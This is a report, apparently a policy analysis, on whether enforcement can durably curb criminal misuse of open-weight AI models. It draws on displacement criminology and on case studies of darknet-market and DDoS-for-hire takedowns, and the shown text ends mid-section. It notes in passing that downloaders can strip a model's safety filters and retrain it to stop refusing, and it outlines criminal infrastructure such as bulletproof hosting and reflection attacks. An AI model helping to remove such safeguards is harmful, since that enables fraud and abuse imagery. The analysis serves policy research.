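# Can law enforcement durably suppress criminal misuse of openly available AI models?

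## Open models, criminal misuse and what enforcement can reach

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters as a file that anyone can download, run and alter. These models can write text and software and generate pictures, and criminals can get them as easily as researchers and businesses can. Governments can respond broadly with supply-side controls or enforcement actions. Supply-side controls limit the model, or access to it, before anyone commits a particular crime with it. Enforcement actions are arrests, prosecutions, seizures, civil suits or sanctions against offenders or their services. How much enforcement can achieve when nobody can recall the model is still disputed, and much of the dispute is about which parts of a crime an offender can replace for free.

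### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it learns during training and uses to answer requests. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank, points out that weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy.

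The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers, and customers send requests through a chat app or an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). The provider can therefore watch the traffic, close accounts, change the model or withdraw it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer because it could not check users' nationalities in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day as the order, Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order but said it was complying.

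The next day, according to a July article in Lawfare, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 as a download under a permissive licence. A similar order to Z.ai a week later would have achieved much less, because each download is a complete copy that runs without any contact with the developer. Its owner can pass it on, and the developer has no list of who holds one. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI models. When OpenAI learned in 2025 that an update to its hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, it restored the earlier version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download more than three million times a month from the repository Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a model becomes much harder to get once companies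 stop offering it. This is weaker than a recall but may still matter to an offender with little skill or patience.

A developer that releases a model openly also loses control over its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists monitoring use, banning users and withdrawing the model among the options a developer permanently loses. It also estimates that recent open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks.

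Many users of open models rent access from an inference provider, a company that runs the models on its own or leased machines. Others host the models themselves, which is expensive for the largest ones. RUSI estimates that the hardware for one frontier model released in July 2026 would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the expertise that such models require concentrates their misuse among well-resourced actors. Smaller models, including many image generators, run on a single graphics card. Investigators therefore face two quite different situations, depending on whether an inference provider is involved.

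### What criminals do with the models

Fraudsters use AI to write phishing messages and call-centre scripts and to clone voices. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) describes voice bots that screen potential victims before a human takes over the call. Hackers use AI to write malicious software and find flaws to exploit. Abusers use "nudify" apps and similar tools to make sexual images of real people. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2.2% said someone had done this to them. Offenders also generate child sexual abuse material, and according to Casper and colleagues they most commonly use modified open-weight image models to do so.

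That last finding seems to conflict with RUSI's report that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models, which people reach through a provider. Both can be true, because RUSI's examples are mainly fraud and intrusions, for which hosted chatbots are convenient and work well. Some of the imbalance probably also arises because providers can detect misuse of their own services, while nobody has a similar view of a model running on a private computer. OpenAI, for example, could report in July 2026 that it had disrupted a Cambodia-based scam network because the scammers were using ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that most evidence on harm from fake content comes from incident databases, which collect individual cases and cannot be used to calculate a rate. Any claim that criminal use of open models is common or rare therefore deserves some suspicion.

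### The chain from model to victim

Suppose someone downloads an open image model and sets up a website that sells fake nude pictures of real people. The seller needs several things besides the model, and the law's power over each is different.

Enforcement has the least control over the model file. A government can press the repository that hosts the file to remove it, or sanction the developer, if either is within its reach. The US government was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and liability for American companies that host Chinese models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, doubts that an outright ban on downloads would be lawful in the United States. Removing the file from a repository stops only future downloads from that repository.

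A model needs a computer to run on. If the seller rents a server, police can seize it, but they need to know where it is, have a warrant that is valid there and get cooperation from the host or government. Europol describes "bulletproof" hosting companies that systematically ignore abuse notices and court requests. It also describes servers leased through several layers of companies in different countries, so that a legal request reaches only an intermediary and the evidence arrives late or incomplete. Some criminal networks have begun to buy their own machines, which Europol says lets them avoid seizure warrants. A self-hosted model is well suited to this. Police can still seize the machine if they already know its address, but there is no hosting company to lead them to it.

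Arrest and prosecution require an identified suspect in a country that will arrest or extradite them, and evidence that will stand up in court. Encrypted messaging and traffic routed through hijacked home devices make offenders hard to identify, and Europol complains that providers have often deleted the relevant records by the time investigators ask. The difference between hosted and open models matters a good deal here because a hosted model's provider can keep records. Anthropic, for example, required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5. An offender who runs an open model at home may leave logs only on a machine that the police have not found.

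Most criminals would rather rent a tool than build one, so a seller's website may serve thousands of customers. Such a site can be the target of a takedown, which is the seizure or forced closure of a website, server or service used for crime. A company or victim can also bring a civil suit, asking a court to order the operator to stop or pay damages, or to order an intermediary to hand over the web address. The standard of proof is usually lower than in a criminal trial, but an order works only if someone within the court's jurisdiction obeys it. A criminal service can include more than software. In a fraud case in October 2025, police arrested seven Latvians who rented out telephone numbers for creating fake accounts. The business ran on about 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards, with numbers registered to people from more than 80 countries, and customers had used it to open more than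 49 million accounts. Europol says criminals have to buy such cards in bulk abroad and carry them to the SIM farms, which gives police a chance to intercept them.

Customers also have to find the service and pay for it. Advertising runs mostly on big online platforms, which a regulator or court can reach if the platform does business in its territory. Governments can target payments with sanctions, which forbid people and companies under their law to deal with a named party and usually freeze its assets. Sanctions work to the extent that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges obey them. Police can also seize payment services. In Switzerland in November 2025, they seized three servers, the web address and more than €25 million in cryptocurrency from Cryptomixer, which had blended more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin since 2016 to hide where it came from. Europol reports that criminals in a hurry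 already prefer mixing services that run as automatic programs on a blockchain, with no operator approving each transaction.

Many investigations never start unless a victim comes forward. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, embarrassment and fear of further harm keep people and institutions from reporting, and tracing a fake picture to its maker is especially hard when the maker used an open model.

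### What counts as durable suppression

An enforcement action durably suppresses misuse if misuse, including any that moved elsewhere, stays below the level expected without the action. Leaving out any part of this definition can change the answer.

Suppose a fraud service causes 1,000 thefts a month in a growing market and, without intervention, would cause 1,200 a month a year from now. Police seize its servers. A year later, what remains of the service causes 400 thefts a month, and rival services cause 300 more because they took over its customers. The total is 700 instead of the expected 1,200, so the seizure is still preventing 500 thefts a month. Counting only the seized service's thefts would overstate the reduction as 800, while comparing the total with last year's count would understate it as 300.

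The 300 thefts that moved to rivals are displacement, the shift of crime to another place, time, target, method or offender. If the total climbs back towards 1,200, that is the rebound, and if it reaches 1,200, the police have only achieved a delay. In a fast-growing market, the total could pass the old 1,000 while the action was still preventing thefts. AI crime may well be such a market, which would make before-and-after counts especially misleading. Criminologists instead use past trends and comparison groups to estimate the level expected without the action.

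All those numbers are rarely available for real cases. In June 2025 police in five European countries closed Archetyp Market, a drug marketplace on the dark web (the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software) with more than 600,000 users and over 17,000 listings. They arrested its administrator in Barcelona. Two other large markets shut down soon afterwards, and Europol thinks this may have been because their operators feared being next. That would be a diffusion of benefits, a fall in crime beyond what the police had targeted. Then in July a new market, BlackOps, opened with 41,942 listings, and by the end of November it had 63,979. Europol takes this growth as a sign that users migrated. The growth is decent evidence of displacement, but listings are a poor measure of its size because they count what sellers offer rather than what buyers bought.

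### Two expectations

One view holds that nothing can contain misuse once a capable model is openly available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight models, provides the premises: nobody can recall a released model, users can bypass its safeguards, and current governance frameworks are not equipped to deal with the result. If police close a service, its operator or a rival still has the model file and can rent another server and reopen. The offender loses only what could not be copied, which may be very little when hardware is cheap and hosts are uncooperative. Someone who holds this view should expect quick rebounds and heavy displacement after almost any enforcement action.

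The opposing view is that enforcement can target what offenders need besides the model files. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that offenders would have to get dangerous weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these. A ban would drive such models underground, where ordinary users would find them about as appealing as stolen credit cards. On this account, the main gap is facilities and customers outside American jurisdiction. Khawam likewise accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, meaning things a crime needs that criminals cannot easily copy or replace, such as a payment route, a server or a trusted brand. If this view is right, suppression should last only where enforcement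 targets chokepoints rather than copies of a model.

The Tech Policy Press argument is stronger for the largest models than for small ones, and it does not apply to copies that people already have. The argument from cost is weak because it treats the model as the scarce ingredient in the crime, which it often isn't. A scam operation needs telephone numbers, bank accounts, staff and a plausible front, and a free text generator replaces only some of the staff.

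Police have only a short record of action against open models. They have a longer one against other crimes whose tools are easily copied, such as ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and DDoS-for-hire services, which sell floods of junk traffic that knock websites offline. Those crimes have operators and paying customers, but some misuse of open models has neither. An offender who makes abuse images at home for private use needs only a graphics card and a model file. Police have no service to seize or payment to trace, so they will usually find that person only through other activity, such as an attempt to share the images.

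## Displacement theory and how the effect of a crackdown is measured

Research on street crime fairly clearly contradicts the hydraulic model, which holds that offenders need to commit a certain amount of crime, so police who block one opportunity only push them towards another. The prediction that a closed criminal service will simply reopen elsewhere is a version of this model. If the model were right, most crackdowns would be a waste of money. Researchers have been testing it since the 1970s, but nearly all of their evidence comes from offences such as burglary, robbery and street drug dealing, and the reasons why street offenders often fail to move are weaker online.

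### Why offenders switch, or don't

In 1976 the criminologist Thomas Reppetto listed five ways crime can shift after a preventive measure. Andresen (2010), in *Displacement*, calls them territorial, temporal, tactical, target and functional displacement. If police close a website that sells fake nude pictures of real people, its operator could rent a server in another country (territorial), wait six months and start again (temporal), sell through a messaging app (tactical), pick victims who are less likely to complain (target), or switch to card fraud (functional). Robert Barr and Ken Pease later added perpetrator displacement, in which the original offender stops but someone else takes over the business. This is the main worry about arrests, because jailing a seller leaves the customers in place.

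Cornish and Clarke (1987) argued in *Understanding Crime Displacement* that offenders decide whether to switch crimes, rather than switching automatically as the hydraulic model assumes. They used the term "choice-structuring properties" for the features of a crime, such as its payoffs and risks, that make it attractive to a particular offender. An offender who can no longer commit one crime will turn to another only if it offers roughly the same benefits without much more risk or effort.

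The availability of suitable substitutes explains why two measures that affected vehicle theft had very different results. In 1980 Germany began to fine motorcyclists who rode without helmets, which made a thief without a helmet conspicuous. Motorcycle thefts fell, car thefts rose only slightly and bicycle thefts declined. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, suggest that neither substitute suited the thieves, since cars are generally harder to steal and bicycles are less exciting to ride. England required steering locks on new cars from 1971, but older cars without locks remained an almost perfect substitute. The share of new cars stolen fell to about a third of its earlier level, while the risk to older cars almost doubled, according to Hesseling's *Displacement*, a 1994 review of 55 studies.

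By this reasoning, displacement after a takedown depends on how good the nearest substitute is. A copy of the model is a perfect substitute, so an offender who hesitates to switch is probably afraid of losing something else, such as customers or a trusted name.

Clarke and Weisburd were mainly interested in diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement. They describe two ways it happens. One is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate how far the risk of arrest extends. A bus operator in the north of England put working cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism dropped sharply across the whole fleet because children did not know which buses had them. The other is discouragement, in which the risk stays the same but the crime no longer seems worth the trouble. On a British housing estate, removing coin-fed gas and electricity meters from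 homes that had already been burgled reduced burglary throughout the estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding cash.

Both mechanisms could work online. If the operators of two drug markets closed them for fear of being next after Archetyp, as Europol suspects, that was deterrence. A customer who gives up after several sites have vanished with their money has been discouraged. But this kind of deterrence depends on offenders overestimating their risk, and they can learn that they have. In April 1965 New York expanded its transit police from 1,219 officers to more than 3,100 and sent the extra officers to patrol the subway between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Robberies fell in the daytime too, but Hesseling reports that this benefit wore off after about eight months.

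### What the reviews found

The best-known count is in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), which reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as locks, cameras and better lighting that make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. Many evaluations checked for more than one kind of shift, so the review contains 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%. In the 13 studies with enough data to estimate the size of these effects, displacement was on average smaller than the gain from the original measure.

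The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends using these percentages only as a general guide. Its *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers coded each observation by whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, so an observation coded as displacement might be an unrelated rise in crime nearby. Most researchers also looked at neighbouring streets, where displacement is easiest to measure. Only 5% of the studies looked for a shift to other times, and 14% of the observations concerned a shift to other targets.

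Later reviews of police crackdowns found much the same. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) combined evaluations of measures such as directed patrols and crackdowns in small areas. In the 16 evaluations with usable data, police generally reduced crime in the areas they targeted, and crime in the surrounding area was at least as likely to fall as to rise. Reviews of hot-spot policing and of police work across larger areas also found that displacement was uncommon.

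All these studies must have missed some displacement. EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network, gives the example of pickpockets who react to patrols by taking up shoplifting, possibly in a district outside the police department's area. Andresen shows that even complete displacement can go undetected. Suppose nine neighbourhoods form a square, with ten crimes a month in the middle one and about five in each of the others. Police halve the crime in the middle, and the five missing crimes move to five different neighbours. No crime has been prevented, but a rise from five to six is well within normal monthly variation, so a researcher would probably report a success. Andresen concludes that measured displacement is likely to be too low.

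Of these crimes, drug selling is the closest to an online market. Hesseling lists several researchers who found it especially prone to displacement, including one who watched dealers in Amsterdam warn each other by radio and change their streets and hours. A careful study in Jersey City found that neither drug dealing nor prostitution moved to nearby blocks. Offenders told interviewers that other people already controlled the alternative places, though they did change their methods. A darknet market has no comparable territory to defend, and its operator wants more sellers, so one of the main obstacles to moving disappears.

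### Measuring how much crime moved

The weighted displacement quotient, or WDQ, puts a number on the shift. Bowers and Johnson introduced it in 2003, and Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, explain how to apply it to police operations. It requires crime counts from three areas before and after the intervention. A is the targeted area, B is the buffer, where crime would be most likely to go, and C is a control area that follows the general trend:

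WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

The 0 marks the period before the intervention and the 1 the period after. The denominator measures success in the targeted area and is negative if crime there fell relative to the control. The numerator measures what happened in the buffer.

In a hypothetical crackdown, crimes fall from 1,000 to 600 in the target area (A), rise from 500 to 600 in the neighbouring area (B), and stay at 1,000 in the control area (C). The numerator of the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) is 600/1,000 − 500/1,000 = 0.1 and the denominator is 600/1,000 − 1,000/1,000 = −0.4, so the WDQ is −0.25. The rise in B offset a quarter of the fall in A, and the crackdown still prevented 300 crimes. A WDQ of −1 would mean that displacement had cancelled the whole gain, and a value below −1 that the crackdown had made matters worse. A WDQ of zero shows no sign of displacement or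 diffusion. Positive values indicate diffusion of benefits to B, and above 1 the benefit in B is larger than the benefit in A.

Crime trends in the control area can reverse the conclusion. Suppose crime was rising generally and C went from 1,000 to 1,250, with A and B as before. The top becomes 600/1,250 − 500/1,000 = −0.02, the bottom becomes −0.52, and the WDQ is about +0.04. The 100 extra crimes in B now count as very slight diffusion, because crime grew more slowly in B than in C.

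The WDQ can suggest diffusion even when the operation failed. If crime rises in both A and B relative to the control, the numerator and denominator are both positive, and so is the quotient. Ratcliffe and Breen guard against this by reporting the numerator and denominator separately as well as the quotient. The WDQ also has no built-in margin of error, and it varies widely when the denominator is close to zero.

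A related statistic subtracts the changes instead of dividing them, and uses a second control area matched to B. If that second control stays at 500 in the first example, the net effect is −400 + 100 = −300 crimes. Assuming that crimes occur independently at a steady average rate, the standard error is the square root of the sum of all eight counts, or about 75, so a fall of 300 is very unlikely to be chance. If every count were a hundred times smaller, the net effect would be −3 with a standard error of about 7.5, which is indistinguishable from noise. The same behaviour by offenders can therefore produce a clear finding or none, depending on how many crimes are counted, so the effect of a crackdown is hard to measure for crimes that victims rarely report.

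### Why online crime has no natural control area

These methods work because places are separate. Street offenders tend to stay close to home and to areas they know, so a researcher can draw a buffer around the targeted streets and find a similar district across town that the crackdown will hardly affect. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) point out in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* that online activity is not tied to place in this way, and that researchers have to decide what counts as a "cyberplace" before they can use such methods.

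A user of a closed market can reach every other market with about the same effort. If police shut one of five similar sites, the other four are the obvious control group, but customers will also move to them, so they cannot serve as both the buffer area (B) and the control area (C). News of an arrest also reaches every operator on the same day, which may deter crime on the control sites and make the takedown look less effective than it was. Customers arriving from the closed site would raise crime on the control sites and make the takedown look more effective than it was. It is hard to know which error is larger in a given case.

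Researchers often use the period before a crackdown as the control. In an interrupted time series, they count crimes at regular intervals over a long period before the crackdown, estimate the trend and seasonal pattern, and project these forward. They then compare the projection with the actual counts. The comparison can show the immediate drop, any later change in the growth rate, and when crime returns to the projected level.

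For example, suppose a type of attack happens 1,000 times a week and has been growing by 10 a week. Police seize the largest service, attacks drop to 600, and they then grow by 30 a week. By week 14 there are 1,020 attacks, compared with the 1,140 projected from the earlier trend, so the takedown is still preventing 120 attacks a week. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss this effect because attacks are already above their original level. Attacks reach the projected level in week 20, at 1,200. By then the takedown has prevented about 4,000 attacks, with no lasting change in the weekly level. Researchers have used interrupted time series to measure the effect of takedowns of DDoS-for-hire services, where the counts run into the thousands.

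Projecting the earlier trend forward shows the effect of a takedown only if that trend is a good guide to what would have happened without it. A new tool, a price change or another arrest in the same week can also change the trend. Short records make the projection less reliable. *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis*, a 1981 study by Thomas Gabor, used an early and simple form of projection to assess a scheme in Nepean, Ontario, where residents engraved identification numbers on their belongings and put warning stickers on their doors. Growth in residential burglary fell from 11.6% to 8.8% a quarter, but the rate did not differ significantly from the projection in any of the six quarters after the scheme began.

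Gabor also compared households that joined the scheme with households that didn't. Over eighteen months, the first group had no burglaries and the second had 34. But the households that joined had suffered less than half as much burglary even before the scheme started, probably because cautious people were more likely to sign up. The difference may therefore not show that the scheme protected them or displaced burglary onto their neighbours. The same bias would affect a comparison between websites that police managed to seize and those they didn't, since careless operators are easier to catch.

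### Darknet drug markets

Darknet drug markets are a good test of displacement because anyone with the right browser can view their pages. Researchers can copy the listings repeatedly and estimate sales from buyers' feedback, which gives them a far better record than they have for most online crime.

The FBI closed Silk Road, the first large darknet market, in October 2013 and arrested its founder, Ross Ulbricht. Silk Road 2.0 opened the next month. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, tracked 16 markets between 2013 and 2015 and found that the closure led to a larger and more varied trade, spread over many competing sites. In November 2014, American and European police seized Silk Road 2.0 and several other markets in Operation Onymous, but Agora and Evolution, two of the largest, survived. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni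 (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, found that trade recovered within about two months. The surviving markets were very close substitutes, and buyers and sellers could easily move to them.

In 2017 police planned a crackdown around displacement. Dutch officers secretly took over a market called Hansa in June and kept it running. In early July the American authorities closed AlphaBay, the largest market at the time, and many of its users moved to Hansa, where police were collecting their messages and delivery addresses. Police shut Hansa later that month and revealed the operation. In *Lost in the Dream?*, Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) looked for sellers from both markets on Dream Market, the main remaining market. Sellers from AlphaBay mostly carried on as before. Those from Hansa were more likely to appear under new names and encryption keys, or not to appear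 at all. A seller who takes a new name loses the ratings that persuade strangers to buy.

This is decent evidence that the Hansa operation took something from sellers that they could not copy, but weaker evidence that it reduced drug sales. A seller who seems to have quit may have returned under a name that researchers failed to match, and buyers could still buy from the remaining sellers.

Operation TorNado, which ran from May 2025 to October 2026, targeted people instead of sites. Europol and police in 14 countries arrested 354 sellers and buyers who had used five markets that were already offline, including Archetyp (Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*). The United States made 132 of the arrests, Britain 59 and Finland only one, though Finnish police questioned suspects 159 times. Investigators also pursued people on forums, in one-seller shops and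 on encrypted messaging services, while Europol's analysts traced payments on the blockchain.

An operation like this avoids one weakness of a takedown, since a seller in custody cannot register on the next market. It may also deter people who thought they were safe once their market closed. The obvious risk is perpetrator displacement. Europol still reports that closed markets are quickly replaced, and that the new ones increasingly specialise in one kind of crime. The arrests and seizures, which included more than 4.8 tonnes of drugs in the United States, measure police work and not its effect on the trade. That effect will be very hard to estimate because the 354 people were arrested over eighteen months, so there is no single date at which to look for a drop.

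### An experimental market

Hansa's sellers lost their reputations as a by-product of police surveillance. Police could also attack reputations directly, and researchers can test that approach in a laboratory with a control group. Gallo, Heath and colleagues (2026), in *How to Disrupt a Market*, recruited 392 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in markets of three sellers and four buyers. Each market ran for 20 rounds.

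Sellers chose what quality of good to make and could lie about it when advertising. A "super" good cost 50 points to produce and was worth 150 to the buyer, while a regular one cost 10 and was worth 30. Buyers saw the price, the claimed quality and the seller's past ratings, but learned the real quality only after paying. They then rated the seller from one to five. People who buy stolen card numbers from strangers are in roughly the same position as these buyers.

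Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned the groups to four conditions, with 14 groups in each. In the first, every purchase had a 20% chance of never arriving, and the buyer did not know that anyone had interfered. In the second, every rating had a 20% chance of being replaced with a different one chosen at random. The third combined both interventions, and the fourth had neither. The results come from the last ten rounds.

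Failed deliveries cut market efficiency by 70% compared with the undisturbed markets. Sellers' earnings fell by 63%, while buyers' earnings did not change. Corrupted ratings had no effect on efficiency. Gallo and colleagues think this may be because buyers tended to return to a seller they had just dealt with, so they could rely on their own experience instead of the ratings.

The 70% figure needs careful interpretation because it measures efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved, and lost deliveries reduce that share sharply. A super good normally creates a gain of 100 points, but if it is lost in delivery, the seller's 50 points of cost are wasted. The lost goods therefore explain part of the fall, although a significant fall remained after Gallo and colleagues adjusted for them. The number of goods sold fell by only 18%. If one in five of the goods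 sold also failed to arrive, buyers received about a third fewer goods, which is probably the figure a police force would care about.

Failed deliveries also made the market more concentrated. The largest seller's share was 59%, compared with 41% in the undisturbed markets. A seller with two sales in a round had a 4% chance of losing both, while a seller with one sale had a 20% chance of losing it, so small sellers more often ended a round with no completed sales and an angry customer. Police might welcome having a few large targets, but they might also have helped create a more powerful criminal.

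The experiment used random assignment, which real takedowns lack, so its causal claim is much stronger than any in the darknet studies. But its design excludes displacement. Buyers could not leave for another market, new sellers could not enter, and nobody could start again under a new name, as ransomware groups do after police expose them. Participants were playing for points and faced no risk of arrest. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that unreliable delivery damages trust within a closed market, but no evidence about how quickly real criminals would leave for a better one.

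Police also need to be able to interfere with what a seller delivers. A bank can cancel stolen cards after they are sold, and an agency can exploit flaws in malware or damage the network of hijacked computers that a seller rents out. Police could similarly interfere with an AI service that runs on a criminal's server, but a customer who has already downloaded the model no longer needs the seller to deliver anything.

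## Takedowns of DDoS-for-hire services

DDoS-for-hire services, usually called booters or stressers, are websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with junk traffic and can take down a website or a home internet connection. A month's access typically costs $10 to $20. Customers need no technical skill because they only have to enter the target's internet address. According to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of police action against booters, a typical attack lasts five to ten minutes. That is long enough to disrupt a school's online exam or to knock an opponent out of an online game, which is what most customers want.

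Starting a booter is not much harder than using one. In *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) found that most operators use ready-made scripts and website code from the internet. An operator who loses a website therefore still has the software, just as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model keeps their copy.

### How researchers count the attacks

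Many booters use reflection. The booter sends a small request to a badly configured machine, such as a server that tells other computers the time, and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the machine sends a much larger reply to the victim. Since 2014, researchers at Cambridge have run honeypots, decoy machines that look usable to a booter but don't pass the traffic on. Whenever a booter tries to use one, the honeypot records the victim's address and the time.

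Booters also publish running totals of their attacks to impress customers, and the Cambridge researchers record these every week. *Booting the Booters*, a 2019 evaluation of police action by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, tested the reliability of both sources. It compared the honeypot records with the attack log of a large booter called Webstresser. The honeypots had caught 97% of the attacks that used three common kinds of reflection, but only a third of all the attacks in the log. One booter had started its public counter at 150,000 instead of zero. Still, the honeypot counts and the booters' totals fell sharply in the same weeks, which would be unlikely if the operators were making up their figures.

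DDoS attacks are among the few crimes that can be counted worldwide each week without relying on victims to report them. The counts also show differences between countries. Games usually match players with others in the same country, so the victim's location is a fair guide to the attacker's.

### Court cases, closures and the December 2018 seizures

Collier and colleagues used an interrupted time series analysis of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. They found five periods when attacks fell significantly below the level predicted by the trend and the season, then matched each period to an event in the news. This method can produce false matches, since there were about a dozen well-publicised police actions and court cases over that time. The strongest evidence that a particular event mattered is that attacks fell in the countries where one would expect them to.

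Court cases have had little clear effect on attacks. Attacks fell 24% for three weeks around the British sentencing of a man involved in the booter vDOS, and 40% for eight weeks around an American sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. But the vDOS drop was largest in Russia and the Mirai drop in Poland, and other sentencings had no visible effect. Arrests did little better. In their 2021 paper, Collier and colleagues counted 45 arrests in five campaigns. Three of the campaigns, which accounted for 38 of the arrests, had no measurable effect. Operators told the researchers in interviews that people who got caught had made mistakes they themselves would avoid.

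In April 2018 police in several countries arrested the alleged administrators of Webstresser, then the largest DDoS-for-hire service, and seized its domain. Attacks fell by 21%, but only for three weeks. In the Netherlands they rose by 146%, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

The two interventions with longer effects made booters in general harder to find. In October 2016 the owner of HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section and banned booter adverts after a phone call from an FBI agent. Attacks were 30% below the expected level for 13 weeks, and 48% below it in Britain for 15 weeks. The arrest in Israel seven weeks earlier of the two alleged operators of vDOS may explain part of the drop. But the market permanently lost its meeting place. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed, and customers scattered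 across small chat channels, each run by a single booter.

In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 domains, which took seven or eight working booters offline, and announced three arrests. Attacks fell by 32% for ten weeks. They fell by 49% in the United States but did not fall in France, which has many French-language booters. Two of the three leading booters closed, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Attacks began to grow again in March 2019, when one of the closed services came back under a similar name.

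The 2021 interviews help explain why these seizures worked better than arrests. About fifty booters were active at any time, but most rented their attack power from a few large ones. One operator said "70% of my power comes from other sites". The people who ran the large booters' servers found the work tedious, and several quit after the seizures because it no longer seemed worth the risk. Few other people were willing to maintain the servers, though anyone could copy the website code. Booters that had rented from the large ones could no longer deliver the attacks that customers had paid for.

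Payment was another weak point. PayPal closed accounts that it linked to booters, and operators switched to Bitcoin. Ryan Brunt, Prakhar Pandey and Damon McCoy found that only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid by PayPal switched too. Many customers evidently did not want an attack enough to learn how to use cryptocurrency. vDOS probably stayed profitable anyway until the arrests, and because most booters have now moved to cryptocurrency, PayPal is unlikely to have the same effect again.

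### A dispute about whether victims noticed

Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, came to a much less encouraging conclusion about the December 2018 seizures. They had traffic records from two internet providers and an exchange point where networks pass traffic to one another. To learn what booter traffic looks like, they bought attacks on their own equipment from four booters. They then compared traffic in the 30 and 40 days before and after the seizures.

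Requests to the machines that booters use for reflection fell steeply, and at the exchange point, requests to one type of machine dropped to about a quarter of their earlier level. But neither the traffic reaching victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly. One booter that Kopp and colleagues had paid was running on a new domain within three days, and their old login still worked. They concluded that seizing websites does not help victims while the misconfigured machines remain online for others to exploit.

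Collier and colleagues suggest that Kopp and colleagues found a smaller effect because their study covered only four months and could not allow for the season. Booter attacks often rise over the Christmas holidays, so traffic that stayed level could still be lower than it would have been without the seizures. Another likely reason is that the studies counted different things. Kopp and colleagues counted a system as under attack only if it received more than one gigabit per second from more than ten time servers. Collier and colleagues counted attacks of any size, and most of the drop they saw was in attacks using a different protocol, LDAP. This may not fully explain the difference, because Kopp and colleagues also measured the total traffic from other kinds of reflector to victims and found no significant fall. The seizures probably prevented many small attacks for about two months but made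 little difference to the heaviest traffic.

### Adverts aimed at new customers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts warning that DDoS attacks are illegal. The adverts appeared only to UK users aged 16 to 24 who searched for terms related to booters. American gamers use the same English-language booters but did not see the adverts, so they provide a reasonable comparison group, which the other interventions lack.

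Collier and colleagues indexed attacks on the United States and Britain to 100 in June 2016 and measured the slope of each trend. During 2017 the slope was 5.3 for the United States and 3.2 for Britain. During the campaign, which cost only a few thousand pounds, the American slope rose to 6.8, while the British slope fell to −0.1, leaving attacks on Britain flat for about six months.

The adverts probably worked by deterring newcomers. Most booter customers are young, buy a few attacks and lose interest, so booters constantly need new ones, who have to search for a service first. Existing customers would rarely have seen the adverts, which may be why attacks stopped growing but did not fall. The effect ended soon after the campaign did, and attacks on Britain rose sharply again in August. Police in other European countries later ran similar adverts with mixed results, according to Vu and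 colleagues, so the British success may have been partly luck.

### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. American and British police arrested seven people. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December.

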